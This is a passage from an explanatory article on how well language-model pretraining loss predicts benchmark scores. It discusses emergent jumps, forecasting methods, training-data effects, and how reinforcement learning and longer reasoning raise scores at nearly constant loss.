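Past the threshold, the scores that Du and colleagues plotted climb gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The evidence for the bend comes from three long training runs, because their 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance on the four benchmarks. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokenizer. More importantly, it only describes the loss at which scores began to rise in these runs. It doesn't explain why they rose there, and it can't be used to predict the next threshold.

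### Multiple choice and the wrong options

A multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, so exact-match arithmetic cannot explain a jump in the score. The score depends on whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the others. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right. If one of them has 0.5, it gets the question wrong. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases.

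The correct option can even become more probable while the model switches to a wrong answer. For example, a model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01, with the rest of the probability on words that are not among the options. After more training, the correct option has 0.04 and the wrong one 0.06. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 0.69, but the model now chooses the wrong option.

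Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters across five families of openly available base models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely models' results tracked the compute used to train them, at each step from log probability to accuracy. The table gives their results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, using a correlation that compares only rank orders.

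| Measure of the model's answer | Questions whose correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the correct option | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | about 90% (same rank order) |
| Correct option's share of the probability on all options | about 40% |
| Brier score | little or no further change |
| Accuracy (right or wrong) | lower still |

Predictability drops most at the third row, where the wrong options first enter the calculation. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Wrong options also tend to become more probable as compute grows, presumably because a larger model is better at predicting plausible answers. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong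 options changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct one.

Part of the last drop, from Brier score to accuracy, comes from the correlation measure itself. If every model below some amount of compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets the question right, compute perfectly predicts the result. But the rank correlation between them still cannot exceed about 0.87, because the result takes only two values, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls within the middle half of the models. This limit does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, since both measures there are continuous.

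This result also complicates the advice in the mirage paper, which had the same lead author. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggested that continuous measures would probably give better forecasts, but the Brier score is continuous and recovered almost none of the lost predictability. Leaving out the wrong options helps, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a large example. DataDecide, a study of 25 pretraining datasets, found that likelihood-based measures made results on MMLU, ARC and three other benchmarks over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute. Those predictions were for choosing between datasets, which is easier than forecasting a score.

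The probability of the correct option is the easiest quantity to forecast, but Du and colleagues argue that it is the wrong way to measure ability on a multiple-choice test, because a model may be making every option more probable at once. They point to an earlier study in which the probabilities of correct and incorrect options rose together for most of training and separated only near the end. The probability of the correct option is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can tell right from wrong.

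### Skills that models learn suddenly

Scoring rules don't cause every jump, because some remain when researchers measure the probability of a single correct token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such jumps in the Pythia models, a family whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each that differed only in their random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once.

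The probability of the correct next token stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different copies. Some copies of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten copies did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

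A probability is e^(−L), so it curves upwards even when loss falls steadily, and this could explain the jump. But Baherwani and colleagues also found a change inside the model. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. At the jump, several heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of just 16 heads into the snapshot from before the jump, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a real threshold, though for simple tasks and in models far smaller than those people use today.

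Differences between copies matter for the older dispute because published charts of emergent abilities usually show one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models, with different random seeds, to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The researchers could draw a smooth curve or a sudden one for the same task by choosing different seeds. Each copy may learn abruptly while the share of successful copies grows gradually with size.

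*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps during training in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text a model produces, so they are less direct evidence about its skills. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that researchers still cannot say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Both sides of the original dispute were therefore right about some cases. A jump in a published score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model itself until someone has checked it with a continuous measure, a proper baseline for guessing and more than one training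 run.

### Why the average loss hides a rare skill

A model can learn a skill suddenly even though its overall loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this happens because a model learns many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. On this account, the model learns the most frequently useful quanta first. Each one lowers the loss by a small step, and thousands of these steps together look like a smooth curve.

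*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* uses an artificial task to show that sudden drops in loss on individual subtasks can average out to a smooth curve. The task had 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each one, a network had to decide whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

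A worked example shows how little one skill can matter to the average. Suppose that a skill, such as a particular notation in chemistry, helps to predict one token in every 10,000. Before the model learns it, the correct token gets a probability of 0.1%, which is a loss of 6.91. Afterwards it gets 99%, a loss of 0.01. The fall in the average loss is

(6.91 − 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.00069

On a chart like OpenAI's, the loss would fall from 0.904 to 0.903. That drop would take less than two weeks at OpenAI's rate of improvement before 2026, 0.022 a year, and less than two days at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year. Yet on a benchmark that tests only this skill with one-token answers, the score would rise from 0.1% to 99%. If each answer needed ten such tokens, the score would rise from practically zero to 90%.

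Nobody could infer from the average loss that the model had learned the skill, because the loss would also fall by 0.00069 if the model made every token in the text 0.07% more probable, for instance by raising a probability from 0.5000 to 0.5003. That change would have no visible effect on any benchmark. Benchmark authors choose skills that people find interesting, whereas pretraining loss weights each skill by how often it comes up in text.

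In the quantization model, a small improvement in an already low loss could stand for a very large number of new skills, because the skills still missing are rarely needed. If the usefulness of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then the removable loss that remains after the first n skills is proportional to 1/n^α. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia models, so a model must learn 13% more skills to cut the removable loss by 1%, and more than 4,000 times as many to halve it. The quantization model also suggests that researchers could forecast when a language model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill helps to predict the training text.

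It is uncertain how far real language models fit this picture. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell in a single drop, but on most it fell at several sizes. This could be because most tokens depend on many skills, or because learning is gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

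Rare skills and all-or-nothing scoring explain a sudden rise on one benchmark better than the trend of an index. Scores on different tests jump at different times, so averaging many tests smooths out the jumps, as averaging does for the loss. These two effects also cannot explain most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3, whose base models differed in loss by only 0.002. If the loss on benchmark answers had fallen by no more than that, a 50% chance of getting a ten-token answer exactly right would have risen to only 51%. A fall of 0.002 also corresponds to learning only about three skills of the kind in the example, far too few to raise scores across dozens of benchmarks. Most of o3's gain must therefore have come from changes that made correct answers much more likely without making the base model much better at predicting text.

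## How well does loss predict scores, and why can models with equal loss differ?

Among base models trained on the same data, pretraining loss predicts average scores well across many benchmarks, often to within a few points. It predicts scores on single benchmarks less accurately. When the training data differ, the model with the lower loss can be the weaker one.

### Predicting a score in two steps

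The usual way to predict a large model's benchmark scores before training it has two steps. Developers first fit a power law like Hoffmann and colleagues' to the losses of a series of small models and use it to forecast the large model's loss. They then plot each small model's accuracy against its loss and fit an S-shaped curve, which is flat while models are guessing, then climbs, then flattens again near the benchmark's ceiling. The point on this curve at the large model's forecast loss gives its expected accuracy.

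Some researchers predict benchmark scores from a model's loss on general text. Others use task loss, which is the model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers, given the questions. Task loss is closer to what the benchmark tests, but researchers have to measure it separately for every benchmark.

An invented benchmark with four options per question shows how the curve behaves:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(20(L − 0.80)))

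Here L is the loss and 0.25 is the score from guessing. A model can gain at most 0.70 over guessing, so the ceiling is 95%. Real benchmarks often have a ceiling below 100% because some of their answer keys are wrong. Accuracy is halfway between guessing and the ceiling at a loss of 0.80, and the 20 sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

| Loss | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
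| 1.0 | 26% | |
| 0.9 | 33% | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 60% | 27 points |
| 0.7 | 87% | 27 points |
| 0.6 | 94% | 7 points |

Suppose loss falls with compute as L = 0.40 + 0.60/C^0.15, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. Ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.82 and raises accuracy from 26% to 52%. A hundred times the compute gives a loss of 0.70 and an accuracy of 87%, and a thousand times gives 0.61 and 93%. The second tenfold increase lowers the loss less than the first but raises accuracy more, by 35 points compared with 25. The third raises accuracy by only 7 points.

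On this benchmark, a 0.01 fall in loss raises the score by 3.5 points in the middle of the curve and by a quarter of a point at a loss of 1.0 or 0.6. The gain varies even though loss completely determines the score in this example. Likewise, if the power law mispredicts loss by 0.02, the predicted accuracy will be wrong by about 7 points in the middle and by half a point at either end.

A more serious problem is that the scores of weak models provide little information about the top of the curve. Suppose the developer has trained only models with losses between 1.0 and 0.9. A curve with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 0.845 and a steepness of 21 fits their scores as well as the true curve does, because the two never differ by more than 0.2 points in that range. But at a loss of 0.6, the true curve predicts a score of 94%, while the other predicts 60%.

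### How accurate the forecasts have been

Meta used two-step prediction for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and related their task loss to compute. The final run used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these. To fit the S-curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were strong enough to show the upper part of the curve, although they had a different tokenizer and different training data. The forecast was only slightly below the large model's actual accuracy.

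That is impressive over such a distance, but Meta shows it for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, and gives no figure for the error. The post-trained version of the model scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge, so the forecast was probably near the flat top of the curve, where even a poor estimate of the loss gives a good estimate of the accuracy.

A broader test comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three different collections of text. Their second step used the loss on general web text and a simpler curve:

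average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

They estimate ε, k and γ from the data. (The exact-match formula e^(−kL) is a special case in which ε and the k estimated here are both 1, and γ is the number of tokens in the answer.) They used runs that took a twentieth of the compute to predict the 6.9-billion-parameter models' average error rate over 17 tasks. The predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the true error rate, depending on the training text.

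Their forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26%, 80% and 82% for the same three models. On ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, it was off by 5% to 29%. Averaging across tasks helps because forecasts that are too high partly offset those that are too low. The accuracy of the average forecast still depended on including a fairly strong model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out one model with 1.4 billion parameters, the error of their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

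In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict scores on individual benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used for the two models they wanted to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the S-curve to about 1,400 snapshots from the ladder runs. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the fit reasonable when the small models are too weak to show the upper part of the curve.

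Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts missed by about four points on average. On four of them, including MMLU and HellaSwag, they were within two points for both models. The worst forecast was for ARC Challenge, which missed by about 17% of the true accuracy because the power law predicted too high a task loss and the S-curve therefore gave too low a score. Bhagia and colleagues also found that benchmarks were harder to predict when the loss on them fluctuated more from one snapshot to the next. Developers can measure this fluctuation in the small models, so they can tell which forecasts to distrust before the large run.

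It may be better to leave loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute. They first rescale accuracy to a value Q, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and then use

−ln Q = A/C^α

with only A and α to estimate for each benchmark. If a tenfold rise in compute halves −ln Q, for example, then a model at 25% will reach 50% with ten times the compute, 71% with a hundred times and 84% with a thousand.

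The researchers, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The direct method's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the second step amplifying any error from the first, as the invented curve does in its steep middle part. Task loss and other measures of the correct answer all tracked accuracy closely in their models, so the link between loss and accuracy was not the main source of the error.

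Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from model size and amount of data, and missed by more than 30 points. They may have done worse than the Apple team partly because they extrapolated further. The Apple team's largest models used at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs in the fit, whereas the two models that Bhagia and colleagues predicted used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model on the ladder. A good result at 6.7 times does not show that the direct formula would stay accurate over an extrapolation as large as Meta's.

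Each of these forecasts covers models from a single developer. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compares 31 models from many developers, with different designs, tokenizers and training data. It measured each model's loss, in bits per character, on recent web pages, Python code and mathematical papers, and compared this with the model's average scores on 12 benchmarks in the same three areas. The correlation was about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would be a perfect straight line sloping down. Across all three areas together, the correlation was −0.93, and scores typically lay about three points from the line.

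This is the best evidence that loss means something similar across developers, but *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found a straight line partly because it included only well-trained models and left out any that were still near guessing, where an S-curve is flat. On HellaSwag, where the models' average accuracy was already above 80%, the correlation weakened to −0.88. The gaps between rival models are also often smaller than the typical deviation of three points.

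### The tasks that do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the results of Gadre and colleagues' models on all 46 available tasks. As loss fell, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

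They also found that small changes in setup could reverse a result. They compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. At equal loss on held-out web pages, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do better, even though the models and their answers were the same.

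The relationship between loss and accuracy also varied between laboratories. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' models with those of the DataDecide project, which were trained on some of the same text and tested on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy followed a clean curve for DataDecide's models but moved up and down as loss fell for Gadre and colleagues' models. One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues gave their models fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together to reveal one.

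The 39% figure describes models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on one list of 46 tasks, and isn't an estimate of how often loss would fail to predict the scores of today's largest models. Gadre and colleagues based their main result on only 17 of those tasks, chosen because at least one small model had beaten guessing by 10 points. Many of the others, such as MMLU, were too hard for models of this size, which did little better than chance on MMLU. A flat line there means that the models are weak, and stronger models might well follow a curve.

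The successful forecasts also relied on selected benchmarks or models, though. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and Winogrande because the results were noisy, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models at least five points above chance. Both choices are sensible for finding out whether a law exists, but they don't help a developer who can't yet know whether a new benchmark is one of the predictable ones.

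*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still calls predictions of task performance substantially noisier than predictions of loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difficulty to averaging loss over tokens, which discards useful information, and to the lack of a simple formula that can describe tasks that improve, level off or get worse. It instead trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves.

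How well average loss predicts accuracy can differ even between two halves of one benchmark. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extrapolated accuracy over the course of a training run. On ARC Challenge, a curve based on loss was off by 13 points, while the paper's own proxy was off by 2. On ARC Easy, the loss curve was almost exactly right and the proxy was off by 5 points.

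Some of the critics themselves now work on the assumption, in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even where nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. This is compatible with the 39%, because loss can determine a score and still be of little use for forecasting it. On the invented benchmark, every model with a loss of 0.80 scores 60%, but someone who had only seen models at 0.90 and above could not have known whether the score at 0.80 would be 60% or the 50% that the other curve gives.

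Experiments by Lourie and colleagues suggest that researchers often get the first step, from compute to loss, wrong because they tune small models poorly. Before each run, a developer must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law among models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some of the unreliability reported in earlier studies may therefore come from badly tuned small models.

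### Equal loss from different training data

The assumption of equal capabilities rests on Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They built on work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who had found that a model's loss on one kind of text predicts its loss on another:

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach on each kind of text, so the formula relates the removable loss on one kind of text to the removable loss on the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had shown this relationship for one model design and one training method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 snapshots from many models to find out what changes the curve.

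Changing the training data moved it a long way. Changing the tokenizer or the model's design made little difference, and the model's size, the length of text it processes at once and the optimizer settings made almost none. The table compares three models with the same Llama design and 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The held-out loss is averaged over five collections of text, and the average task loss over five benchmarks, including the two shown.

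| Training text | Held-out loss | Average task loss | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material (mixed sources) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models predict held-out text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages has an average task loss 0.74 lower. It therefore gives a typical piece of a correct answer about twice the probability. More than four-fifths of the difference in task loss comes from MMLU's exam questions. On HellaSwag, the model trained on general web pages does slightly better.

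The third model has the lowest average held-out loss but does worse on the tasks than the first. Its average is lowest only because one of the five held-out texts is from the Pile itself, where its loss is 2.75 and the first model's is 3.89. Without that text, the first model would have the lower average, about 3.50 against 3.58. The models' ranking by held-out loss therefore depends on which texts are included.

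The researchers repeated the training with Mamba, a design that works quite differently from Llama. A Mamba model trained on the Pile reached the same held-out loss of 3.41 and an average task loss of 4.70, compared with Llama's 4.68. Across six such pairs, the two designs differed by at most 0.18 in average task loss.

These models are small, and the results measure task loss, not accuracy. On ARC Challenge, Mamba's task loss followed a smooth curve while its accuracy never rose above guessing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention an exception to their rule. When other researchers gradually added layers to a model during training, this markedly changed how loss translated into accuracy.

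The finding matters for OpenAI's curve because developers often change their training data, partly to do better on benchmarks. For Llama 3, Meta used small models to predict how a large one would perform on each candidate data mix, then trained a larger model on the most promising mix and tested it on several key benchmarks. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. A developer that shifts its mix towards textbooks and mathematics can raise its scores without lowering its loss on a fixed sample of code. This may be one reason scores rose during OpenAI's plateau, though OpenAI has not published the data needed to measure the effect. It can't explain the gain from GPT-4o to o3 if the two share nearly the same pretraining.

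### Held-out text that does not match the task

Two models with the same average loss can be better at predicting different kinds of text. Suppose half of the held-out text comes from textbooks and half from online chat. One model has a loss of 0.7 on the textbooks and 0.9 on the chat, and another has the reverse, so both average 0.8. If exam accuracy depends on textbook loss according to the invented curve, the first model will score 87% and the second 33%.

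*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tested how much the match between text and benchmark matters by pairing benchmarks with mismatched text. Loss on web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than loss on mathematical papers did, and loss on code predicted general knowledge scores poorly. A closer match helped even within one area. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematical papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

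These results suggest that loss on a company's own code, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish, predicts scores on programming benchmarks reasonably well, but is less reliable for tests of knowledge, law or medicine unless a developer lowers loss on all kinds of text together. Even for programming, the link may be weak. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) points out that code, unlike natural language, has strict grammar, so a relationship found in one may not hold for the other. A model could lower its loss on code by getting better at predicting brackets and indentation without getting better at finding bugs.

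The forecast can also fail at the first step when the training data differ too much from the test text. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on C4, which is filtered for English, their power law often failed to predict the loss on code. In the Apple experiments, models trained only on C4 stayed near chance on code and mathematics, although their scores on eight other tasks rose with compute as predicted.

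Some scores lie above the line because the model was trained for the test. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found that three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their loss predicted. It also found signs that their training data had included benchmark questions.

### Different solutions with the same loss

A model's billions of parameters can be set in many ways that predict text equally well. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) shows that some of these settings work better than others for later tasks. In its comparisons of models with the same pretraining loss, models did better when they were trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, when they had ordinary rather than adversarial training, and when they were larger.

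The paper's explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to end up in some parameter settings rather than others, even when all of them have the same loss. With ordinary training, the settings it tends to reach happen to transfer well. Loss can't measure this improvement because it is the same for all of these settings.

The 2022 result on size conflicts with later work. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference to task loss once held-out loss was equal, and Du and colleagues found the same for the models they trained. The most likely explanation is that the 2022 effect is strongest when loss is close to its minimum, and most of the later models were far from it. If so, the effect should grow as developers approach the minimum, but the fall in loss in 2026 shows that OpenAI's earlier plateau was still well above it.

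### When more pretraining makes the finished model worse

Developers often train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, because a small model is cheaper to run. The extra text usually lowers the loss a little further, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) shows that it can also make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. The paper compares two snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one taken after 2.3 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion. After both were instruction-tuned, the one with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

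Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to any change, so the same amount of instruction tuning disrupts more of what a heavily trained model has already learned. You can't predict this from the base model's loss.

The 2% drop is small compared with the effect of training data, and it comes from an extreme case. After 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times Chinchilla's ratio of 20. Llama 3's largest model trained on about 38 per parameter. Overtraining is therefore more likely to be a problem for the small, cheap models that companies sell alongside their best ones than for the largest models. It also can't explain why scores rose during OpenAI's plateau, because it lowers scores while loss improves.

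### When loss is a safe guide

Loss is most reliable for comparing two models of the same family, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, when the held-out text resembles the tasks. Under these conditions, a developer choosing between two optimizers or network designs can usually pick the one with the lower loss without running benchmarks. The tokenizer condition is the easiest to relax, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the tokenizer mattered little once they converted losses to bits per byte. The data condition is the hardest to relax, because when two models are trained on different mixes, the choice of held-out text can determine which has the lower loss. Loss on a single text is therefore a poor basis for choosing between training mixes.

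In a controlled study of multilingual training, *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports correlations of −0.91 to −0.997 between pretraining loss and accuracy on six English tasks. Even when the correlation is this strong, a developer can rely on it only within the range of losses that its models have already covered. Forecasts beyond that range are safer for an average over many benchmarks than for a single one, and safer still if some of the models in the fit already score well above chance.

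OpenAI's chart meets only some of these conditions. The test text is fixed and relevant to programming, and successive models may share much of their training data, but over the whole period the tokenizer changed and the training data almost certainly did too. The chart is therefore better evidence about two models released a few months apart than about the full four years. The most useful thing to know about the 2026 drop in loss is whether OpenAI changed its training mix at the same time. If it did not, the base models' scores should have risen as loss fell, at least on programming tasks. If it added a lot of code, the gain on a general index would probably be smaller.

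## How do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise scores without lowering loss?

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning (RL) and benchmarks are run after it, so RL can change only the scores. RL makes the model far more likely to reach answers that the base model finds only occasionally. Evaluators then usually let the finished model reason at length before it answers. Don't Worry About the Vase credits post-training and reasoning with almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

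### From one success in twenty to nine in ten

In RL on tasks with checkable answers, the model attempts the same problem many times. A program marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or running tests on the code. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Anthropic runs thousands of these set-ups, known as RL environments, according to 机器之心.

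Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 20 attempts, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of solving the problem at least once, but a benchmark that counts only the first attempt would give it 5% on average. RL trains the model to do more of what it did in the successful attempts, and might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 90%.

This takes surprisingly little change in the model's predictions. The smallest change that works moves probability from the wrong solutions to the right ones and leaves the proportions within each group alone. The usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which is how much more probable the new model finds its own attempts than the old model did, on average and in log units. Here it is

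0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.95) = 2.4

If an attempt is 1,000 tokens long, that comes to 0.0024 per token. Real training changes the model more than this minimum. But a score can in principle rise from 5% to 90% while the model's predictions stay almost the same at nearly every position, because only a few choices determine whether a solution works.

Pretraining doesn't make this change by itself because it trains a model to predict what people wrote, right or wrong. If 30% of the answers on a homework forum are wrong, an ideal predictor gives wrong answers a probability of 30%. A model that always gave the right answer would have a higher loss on that forum. RL can therefore make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at mathematics, and the published loss curves would show neither effect.

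RL is a slow way to learn facts, though. However long an attempt is, a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.29 bits on average if 5% of attempts pass. At a loss of 0.9, each token of text carries 1.3 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry about 13,000 bits. Most of these concern wording and other details that no benchmark tests, whereas the mark measures only success. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which is named for this weakness, describes how developers came to rely on RL anyway. Apart from GPT-4.5, they made little progress in scaling up pretraining, so they gave existing pretrained models large amounts of RL instead, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

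### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tools

In a loss test, a model has to assign a probability to the next token as soon as it has processed the previous ones. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and use each step in the next. Suppose a model gets a long multiplication right 5% of the time when it must answer at once, but can split it into 20 steps and get each one right 99.5% of the time. It will get the whole multiplication right about 90% of the time (0.995^20). A reasoning model can also check its work and start again, which base models rarely do, probably because people rarely publish their abandoned attempts.

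Longer reasoning raises scores substantially but takes much more computing power. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rising from roughly 20% to 80% as the computing power used for reasoning increases a hundredfold. Accuracy also rose with the computing power used for RL, but only half as steeply on a logarithmic scale. At that slope, the same gain would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much computing power for RL.

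Evaluators can also let a model try several times. If a program can check the answers, as tests do for software, 20 attempts turn a 5% success rate into 64% without further training. If nothing can check the answers, the evaluator can take the most common answer. This works well when the model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered, but it lowers the score when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Tools also raise scores, because a model can run code instead of doing the multiplication itself, or look up a date it doesn't remember.

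Better pretraining can replace some of this reasoning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are again on different scales.

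| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

More than two-thirds of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with o1. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, but that does not affect comparisons between models from the same company. OpenAI's models are also in the same order on the public index, where Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, between GPT-4.5 and o3. On that index, o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 136.6, close to the 138 of the much larger GPT-4.5, released five months later.

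Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than the previous Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another 7.6. Each came about four months after its predecessor. With reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept about half of its gain over Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which roughly suggests that training and longer thinking contributed equally. This estimate assumes that both models started from the same pretraining, which their equal losses make more likely. But even with reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much before answering as Claude 3.6 Sonnet did, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer reasoning.

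Scores were still rising at nearly constant loss in 2026. From Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248 while the AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2, released in November, had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the August model, at 177.4, even though its loss was also higher, at 0.243.

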